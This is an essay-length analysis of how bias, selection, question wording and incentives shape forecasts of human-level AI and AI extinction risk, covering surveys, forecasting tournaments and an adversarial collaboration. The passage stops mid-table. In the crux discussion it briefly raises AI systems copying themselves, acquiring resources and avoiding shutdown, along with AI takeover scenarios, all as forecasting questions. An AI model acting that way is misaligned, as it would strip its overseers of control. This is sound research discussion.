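In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die. He named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions that humans would upload their minds into computers and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, quotes Kelly's account that the dates matched in every case. Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

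The claim is precise enough to test. If everyone expected a technology to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10. The predicted delay would shrink by one year for each extra year of age.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected from literature published since 1950. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and making judgement calls about phrases such as "during this century".

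For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that year with the predicted year for AI. In an early version of the analysis, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. On that assumption, someone born in 1960 who predicted AI by 2045 would die five years before that date.

If the Maes–Garreau law held, most predictions would fall close to the forecaster's expected year of death. Of the 55 predictions, 12 (22%) fell within five years of it. Some forecasters appeared in the database several times. An earlier blog post by Armstrong, *AI timeline predictions*, used a set of 37 predictions that remained after Sotala had removed such repeats, and six of these (16%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected year of death.

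Neither percentage means much unless we know how many predictions would fall there by chance. One could estimate this by shuffling the ages among the forecasters many times and counting the matches, but Armstrong and Sotala's paper doesn't make this comparison. A rougher check is possible with Sotala's list of 37, in which nine forecasters expected AI in the last ten years of their lives (or the year of their death) and five expected it in the ten years afterwards. That difference favours the law, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance.

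AI Impacts used a later version of the database and a simpler method, correlating forecasters' ages with the delays they predicted before human-level AI. If everyone followed the Maes–Garreau law exactly, the correlation would be −1. If other influences added variation to the predicted delays with twice the standard deviation of the forecasters' ages, it would still be about −0.45. The actual correlation was −0.017, so older people expected AI only very slightly sooner. With around 55 data points, a true correlation of −0.45 would be very unlikely to produce that result, but one of −0.2 could do so by chance, so the data rule out only a strong Maes–Garreau effect.

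### Wishes that do not depend on age

AI Impacts treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking in general does not strongly influence AI predictions, but notes that the law may still hold for other technologies. Someone who fears death has an obvious reason to hope for mind uploading, the subject of Maes's survey, whereas human-level AI would not in itself save anyone's life.

A comparison with life expectancy would miss motives that affect the young and the old alike. Armstrong and Sotala considered one such motive. A forecaster who predicts AI in about 20 years can claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. They found a cluster of predictions around that distance, with 34% of those they classed as expert and 39% of the others falling 16 to 25 years ahead.

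Part of this cluster may come from how Armstrong coded the dates, since he would record a forecast of "10 to 30 years" as 20. The database also had no dates from people who thought AI impossible. *AI timeline predictions* reports that nobody before the 1990s gave a date more than fifty years ahead, partly because sceptics then tended to call AI impossible. Armstrong and Sotala were also struck that 15 predictions that had already expired showed much the same pattern. But a forecast had to be fairly short to have failed by 2012, so that group could not have contained many long ones.

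AI Impacts proposed another test, which checks whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. A correlation would suggest wishful thinking, but it could have another cause. Someone who thinks engineers can build human-level AI by improving familiar, controllable systems has legitimate reasons to expect it to arrive sooner and be less dangerous.

### A column in a spreadsheet

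Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise was of no use in this field. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this finding to a mistake. She noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts, but it did have one for how each forecaster had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry.

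That entry seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition and amateurs who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computer speeds would have counted as a non-expert. The entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. Sotala agreed that they had probably misread the column. Brooks and four others appeared in both groups because they had sometimes, but not always, explained their reasoning.

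Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. "AGI" in his group names stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

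The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Still, their predictions look different, so the database no longer supports the claim that experts and amateurs predict alike. It also doesn't show that the experts are more accurate. AGI researchers might expect AI soon because they understand it better, or because they need other people to believe in their project. They might also have entered the field because they already expected success.

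### Who gives a date, and to which question

Selection could make published dates skew early even if nobody's judgement were biased. A reader of Armstrong's blog post pointed out that people are more likely to discuss AI timelines in public if they think those timelines are short. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years and the other 800 expect it later. If half of the first group publish a date but only one in twenty of the second group do, the literature will contain 100 early predictions and 40 late ones. About 71% of published predictions would then fall within 20 years, although only 20% of the researchers expect human-level AI that soon.

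Estimates also differ between audiences. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, with less uncertainty. At Soares's Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power was around 50%, compared with a median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come and partly to differences between the two questions.

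AI Impacts tries to avoid these problems by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, but invited people can still decline. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports its first survey, gives a response rate of 21%. The rate was about 15% in 2023, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests instead that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Either bias could make the predicted dates too early, because people who expect little from AI may be the least likely to answer.

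The latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a 10% response rate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. This may bias the survey the other way.

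The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be little or no later than the date for tasks. The table shows the year in which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

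| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ so much. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have brought obstacles to mind, much as support theory would predict. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only whether machines could do the work.

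Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half the researchers for the probability that machines would be able to do every task within 10, 20 or 50 years, and the other half for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% or 90%. The first group's answers put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Researchers were assigned to the groups at random, so one group can't have been much more wishful than the other.

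Before attributing an early date to wishful thinking, a reader therefore needs to check which question the forecaster was answering. The surveys also let motivated writers choose between dates, citing 2042 to sound urgent or 2098 to reassure. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the dates depend partly on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

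Estimates of risk also vary with how the question is asked. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the 2024 survey, the median answer to one such question had risen to 10%. Portfolio contrasts this with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. Both results can be right, since a person may take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about misinformation.

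Despite these problems, the surveys are some evidence against the idea that experts always place human-level AI a safe 20 years away. The predicted date for AI that can do every task was 45 years ahead in 2016 but only 18 years ahead in 2024. However, the surveyed researchers may differ from the people who choose to publish predictions.

### Does money favour early dates?

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social and financial pressures distort AI timelines, especially towards early dates. Anyone asking for a large sum to build human-level AI has to claim that success is near enough to be worth the money. Her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave his Human Brain Project €1.3 billion, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

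Fear of a rival can have the same effect. When Japan began an ambitious AI programme in 1982, American companies formed a research consortium and the Pentagon started its own programme. Some American computer scientists later told the *New York Times* privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more government money. Taylor saw a similar pattern in claims that a responsible group must develop human-level AI before a reckless one does.

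She also thought that AI researchers' treatment of critics protected early dates. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. Decades later, when the psychologist Gary Marcus said that current methods could not reason, some researchers replied that he should offer an alternative. If critics must have their own plan for human-level AI, every published view will include some reason to expect it.

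Taylor thought motivated reasoning was the usual cause, and she did not accuse most of these people of lying. But she called the result a scam, and critics objected that the word blurred the difference between fraud and an honest mistake.

One critic objected that anyone looking for pressures towards early dates would find a few striking examples, whether or not those pressures were stronger than the opposite ones. An equally convincing essay might have argued that money and prestige favour late dates. If so, Taylor's examples had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's mind about which way the bias runs overall. Taylor replied that courts hear one side at a time and still find some cases stronger than others, and that she could not have written an equally good case for the other side without lying.

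Other participants began to make that case. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew their money, and feared that hype would cause another. Saying that human-level AI was far away therefore protected their funding and made them look scientifically respectable. Another participant noted that universities and think tanks benefit from warning that a new technology is dangerous, because governments will then want their advice. This gives them a motive to exaggerate risk, but not necessarily to predict an early date.

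The direction of the pressure also depends on what the funder believes. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum post from December 2025, makes nearly the opposite accusation to Taylor's. It claims that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, had poor timelines and underestimated the chance of disaster, and that these beliefs controlled where the money went. The post invites readers to refute the claim, so it is evidence only of what one critic believes. But if a funder holds a firm view, applicants have a reason to share it, whatever it is.

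Taylor's cases show that people sometimes gain from predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon. The cases do not show how much this has shifted the average forecast, or that it outweighs the pressure to sound cautious. One of her critics suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating. An investigator could also compare the date a researcher gives in a funding application with the date she gives anonymously. If the dates in applications were consistently earlier, that would show that the pressure favours early dates, at least among people who apply for funding.

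Six years after the debate, a participant who had doubted AI's practical importance wrote that its promoters had been broadly right about how much it would grow, whatever their incentives. Anyone who had inferred from those incentives alone that the promoters were wrong would have committed the genetic fallacy.

### The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics attribute a different motive to AI companies. They say executives talk about human extinction to make their products sound powerful and to draw attention away from harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test whether such talk distracts ordinary readers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues ask whether it distracts companies and governments.

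Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from existing harms. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

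Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have also been prominent in policy for other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

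Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. They concede there may be some trade-offs, for example if a government has to choose between rules for cleaning biased training data and rules against an AI takeover. Their evidence counts more strongly against the claim that existing harms get no attention than against the claim that they get less than they otherwise would. Testing the second claim would require knowing what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

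Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. He might therefore prefer the distraction argument to fail. Readers can still look up the investment figures and the governor's decisions and judge whether they support the conclusion.

### When a motive should change a listener's mind

Uuk's employer matters less than it would if he had only given his opinion. Even then, a motive need not make an opinion worthless, as it did when Ana decided that a salaried expert would have warned her either way. Suppose Ana gives a 10% probability to the claim that a planned AI system is dangerous, and then an expert warns her that it is. She thinks he would give this warning 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Her new probability is

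$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{(0.1 \times 0.9) + (0.9 \times 0.1)} = \frac{0.09}{0.18} = 50\%$$

Now suppose the expert raises money for his institute by warning of dangers. Ana still thinks he would warn her 90% of the time if the claim were true, but she now thinks he would do so 60% of the time if it were false:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{(0.1 \times 0.9) + (0.9 \times 0.6)} = \frac{0.09}{0.63} \approx 14\%$$

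The warning is now much weaker evidence because false alarms have become more likely. If Ana learned that the expert had often turned down money and announced that a danger was negligible, she might lower her estimate of the false-alarm rate back to 10%, which would return her probability for the claim to 50%. A motive matters here only if it changes how often the person would say the same thing when it was false.

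A financial motive can also make a warning more persuasive, if the person giving it stands to lose money. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and then an engineer who would lose her bonus if the company delayed the system warns that it is. Ana thinks the engineer would speak up 30% of the time if the system were dangerous and 1% of the time if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the warning would raise Ana's estimate from 10% to about 77%.

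It can be hard to tell which way a motive biases a claim. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews about the risks of superintelligence with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her warning could serve the company by making its technology sound powerful, or harm it by encouraging regulation. Viewers would discount her warning or give it extra weight depending on which effect they assumed.

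The number of people who agree can also mislead. Two independent experts like the first one would raise Ana's estimate from 10% to 90%. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed to be interviewed were mostly people with something to say. If Palisade could have found a dozen worried employees whether or not the danger was real, finding them is almost no evidence of danger. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative.

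These discounts apply only to testimony, not to reasons a listener can check. Grace surveys AI researchers for a living, so she had a reason to hope their forecasts contained some information, and her correction of Armstrong and Sotala supported that hope. But anyone could open the spreadsheet and count 62 entries marked "expert authority", so the count is equally good evidence of a mistake whoever makes it.

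Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. If that isn't possible, readers can ask whether they would find a prediction more convincing if it came from Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury. If their judgment depends on who made the prediction, they are still relying on testimony.

Taylor doubted that readers could completely ignore the people behind an argument, because social pressures affect which papers researchers write and which ones readers see. This is a reason to look for missing evidence, such as failed experiments or arguments for a later date.

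## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the search for sources of disagreement

Surveys record what people believe at one moment, so they can't reveal whether a good argument from the other side would change anyone's mind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, gathered 169 people and offered them prizes for persuading one another. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or extinction risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

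The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's work. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

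A prize for persuasion alone would have favoured whoever told the most compelling story. Tying the prize to the accuracy of the people persuaded removes that advantage, but only if somebody can measure their accuracy. The organisers could do that within a few years for questions about AI test scores or the price of hydrogen, but they would have to wait until the end of the century for the question of human extinction by 2100.

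### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

For such questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person a prize that shrinks with the square of the distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

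Suppose Farid has to estimate the chance that a pandemic will kill a billion people by 2100, and the other team's median turns out to be 4%. If he answers 5%, he is off by 1 point and the squared distance is 1. If he answers 10%, he is off by 6 points and the squared distance is 36. Farid can't see the other team's answers in advance, but he expects its members to be competent and to look for the best estimate, so his best strategy is to look for it too.

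The two teams could also do well by agreeing on an answer that took little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win only if they all give the same figure. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on one of these figures, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, the other two have to do it as well to match her figure.

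Hard work doesn't protect the teams from an error they share. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster gives some weight $\alpha$ to being right and some weight $\pi$ to winning the prize. If her own best estimate is $a$ and she expects the other forecasters to average $m$, her best answer is

$$f = \frac{\alpha a + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

In the model, everyone's information is correct on average, so a forecaster has no reason to expect other people's estimates to differ from her own, and she reports what she believes. But suppose both teams rely on histories of disease that leave out laboratory accidents, and arrive at 2%. Farid has counted the accidents and believes the figure is 8%. If he cares three times as much about the prize as about being right, he will answer (8 + 3 × 2)/4, or 3.5%. The people who answer 2% will win the largest prizes, although their figure is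 a quarter of what it should be.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because useful information rarely stays private when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This calculation assumes that the 50 people search independently. If they trained in the same field and read the same websites, they may all miss the article for the same reason.

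The method worked well in a test on questions whose answers soon became known. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for forecasts close to the real outcomes, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. On a stricter measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

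However, the superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than any of these groups on the main measure, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well also came close to the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters, or any other group, are accurate about extinction. Reciprocal scoring can therefore give people a reason to think carefully about extinction, but a high score doesn't show that they reached the right answer.

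### A gap that debate did not close

The table gives the median probabilities for events before 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The figures in the two rows on AI come from AI experts, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was about eight times that of the superforecasters. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they didn't. Neither group persuaded the other much. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but Rosenberg,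 Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the difference was much larger for AI.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the two groups knew different things. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with many other questions, was too little time to absorb them. This is the easiest of the possible explanations to test. If it is right, a longer discussion of AI alone should bring the groups closer to agreement.

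Honest people could also disagree because they have different priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with the same prior, and each knows the others' current probabilities and knows that the others are rational, they can't end up with different probabilities. The tournament's participants did, so at least one of these conditions failed. Their priors may have differed, or each group may have doubted the other's reasoning. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, a period in which the world usually changes little, which may have given them a prior against drastic change.

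Small movements are also poor evidence of stubbornness when priors are far apart. Suppose Gita starts at 0.1% and Hugo at 10%, and both correctly apply a likelihood ratio of 3 to the same alarming discovery. Gita moves to 0.3% and Hugo to 25%, so the gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

Selection could have produced the gap before the tournament began. People who already fear extinction are more likely to spend a career on it, and people who expect continuity may do better in short-range tournaments. To test this, researchers could record students' estimates before they choose a field and see which students go on to study extinction. The tournament included only people who had already made that choice, so researchers can't use its data to separate the effect of studying a danger from the effect of already fearing it.

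Motives are even harder to isolate, because a wish can have the same effect on a forecast as a prior belief. The tournament participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. They may have looked harder for confirming evidence on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. But someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would also make extreme forecasts for 2100 but not for next year, and people can overestimate how many others share their view without any wish to exaggerate.

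### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether unequal knowledge explained the disagreement, in a smaller project about AI alone. The project used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Open Philanthropy funded the project with a $150,000 grant, and its staff suggested some of the participants.

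Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The remaining 11 participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

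The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

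Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. Worried participants began with estimates between 4% and 65%. The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million. By the end, the sceptics' lowest estimate had risen a thousandfold. Someone who changes an answer that much after a few weeks probably didn't start with a precise probability in mind.

Failure to understand the other side's arguments doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the arguments they listed for their opponents resembled those the opponents listed themselves. Both sides knew, for example, that sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. One worried participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also depends on many things going right. As with Yudkowsky's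 argument about combining dangers, nobody can tell which side this reasoning favours without estimating the individual probabilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups had failed to engage with each other. It is limited evidence about experts and superforecasters in general, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers picked them for disagreeing strongly. People can also summarise an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

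Adversarial collaborations on topics other than AI risk also sometimes fail to change beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the cruxes explained

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes about AI, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions that people spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes".

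A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind, as well as able to do so. Suppose Ana gives a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe. She also gives a 35% chance to AI systems proving able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. The rules of probability then fix what she should believe if it doesn't happen, because the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present one:

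$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% \approx 20\%$$

Under this rule, sceptics can't expect their estimates to change much. Someone who now gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think there's more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. If she did, her expected future estimate would exceed 0.1%, and she should raise her estimate now.

The question expected to narrow the gap most concerned dangerous abilities like those in Ana's example. It was whether METR, which tests AI systems for such abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

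Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Several surprises together might narrow it further, but the organisers didn't ask how people would respond to combinations. They also concede that they may have missed better questions, and that events up to 2030 may provide little evidence about the seventy years afterwards.

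Some popular topics were not cruxes. In both groups, the median person's view of extinction risk did not depend on whether AI would push average American economic growth above 4% a year by 2030, or on whether it would write successful apps and academic articles on its own. Settling arguments about such forecasts may therefore not change either side's view of extinction.

The two sides might also disagree about what a "yes" to a question meant. If asked to imagine an AI system that resists being shut down, a worried participant may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a minor fault that technically meets the definition. Both might then see the same event in 2030 as confirming what they already believed. Writing precise definitions in advance reduces this problem, but people can still disagree about how serious an event is.

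Each side paid most attention to its own experts. For the sceptics, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if they did and 0.02% if they didn't. For the worried group, it was whether respected alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would become less worried. The median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6% if that happened and otherwise put the risk at about 32%.

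Deferring to peers can be sensible, because a careful colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. People may also defer to avoid standing apart from their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think the first reason is more likely, but we can't tell from these forecasts which it is. Either way, someone who chose her trusted experts partly because they agreed with her should expect few surprises from them.

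### Disagreement about when

Participants agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

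The median sceptic also gave a 30% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years, compared with 40% for the median worried participant. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. However, the outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so participants could give similar probabilities while fearing different outcomes.

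Answers to another question suggest that the longer period mattered more than the wider range of outcomes. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried group, so the groups still disagreed strongly about this century even when the question allowed for many survivors.

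Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often driven less intelligent ones extinct. These look like different priors, but the project can't show how anyone acquired them. A person might expect slow change because she has studied history, or because the alternative frightens her.

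### What the first results revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

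Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
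| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of these questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong on all four questions.

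The experts also did worse than superforecasters on some questions about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but experts did so by more. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did on both these questions and the AI tests, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Enthusiasm for their own subjects might explain this, but a few questions are too little evidence to establish that.

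Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

### Why a good record says little about extinction

The institute found that the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than everyone else. Correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. A weak relationship might have escaped notice, since the participating groups differed so little in accuracy.

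Even a clear correlation between short-range accuracy and forecasts of extinction risk would be hard to interpret, because skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to extinction. Always predicting no change worked well on the tournament's short-range questions, partly because many asked about improbable events that didn't happen. But the same rule would predict that humanity will never go extinct, however great the danger, so its good record is no reason to trust it on extinction.

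Humanity's survival so far also doesn't help us choose between the groups. If the risk of extinction from AI is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, someone who puts the total at 3% would have given humanity a 99.88% chance of surviving the first three years, and someone who puts it at 0.38% would have given it a 99.99% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.999, so surviving those three years should barely change anyone's estimate.

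The results on AI progress are more relevant, but only to one part of the argument. They give someone who expected AI to improve slowly a reason to think it might become dangerous sooner. But nearly all the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. They gave low estimates largely because they doubted that such systems would try to kill everyone or be able to, and an AI winning an Olympiad medal is weak evidence about either.

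### Where public arguments diverge

Adversarial collaborations need opponents who will give up weeks of their time. In *Why They Disagree* (first circulated in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead used language models to compare arguments that people had already made in public. They took the arguments from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and others.

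Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about the effects of AI into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them.

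The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where they contradicted each other. If settling one disagreement would also settle another, only the first counted as a root. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI would develop gradually, so people could build countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody could guarantee control of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that humanity wouldn't get a second chance. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

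For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of such pairs. The table shows each premise type's share of root disagreements, alongside the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
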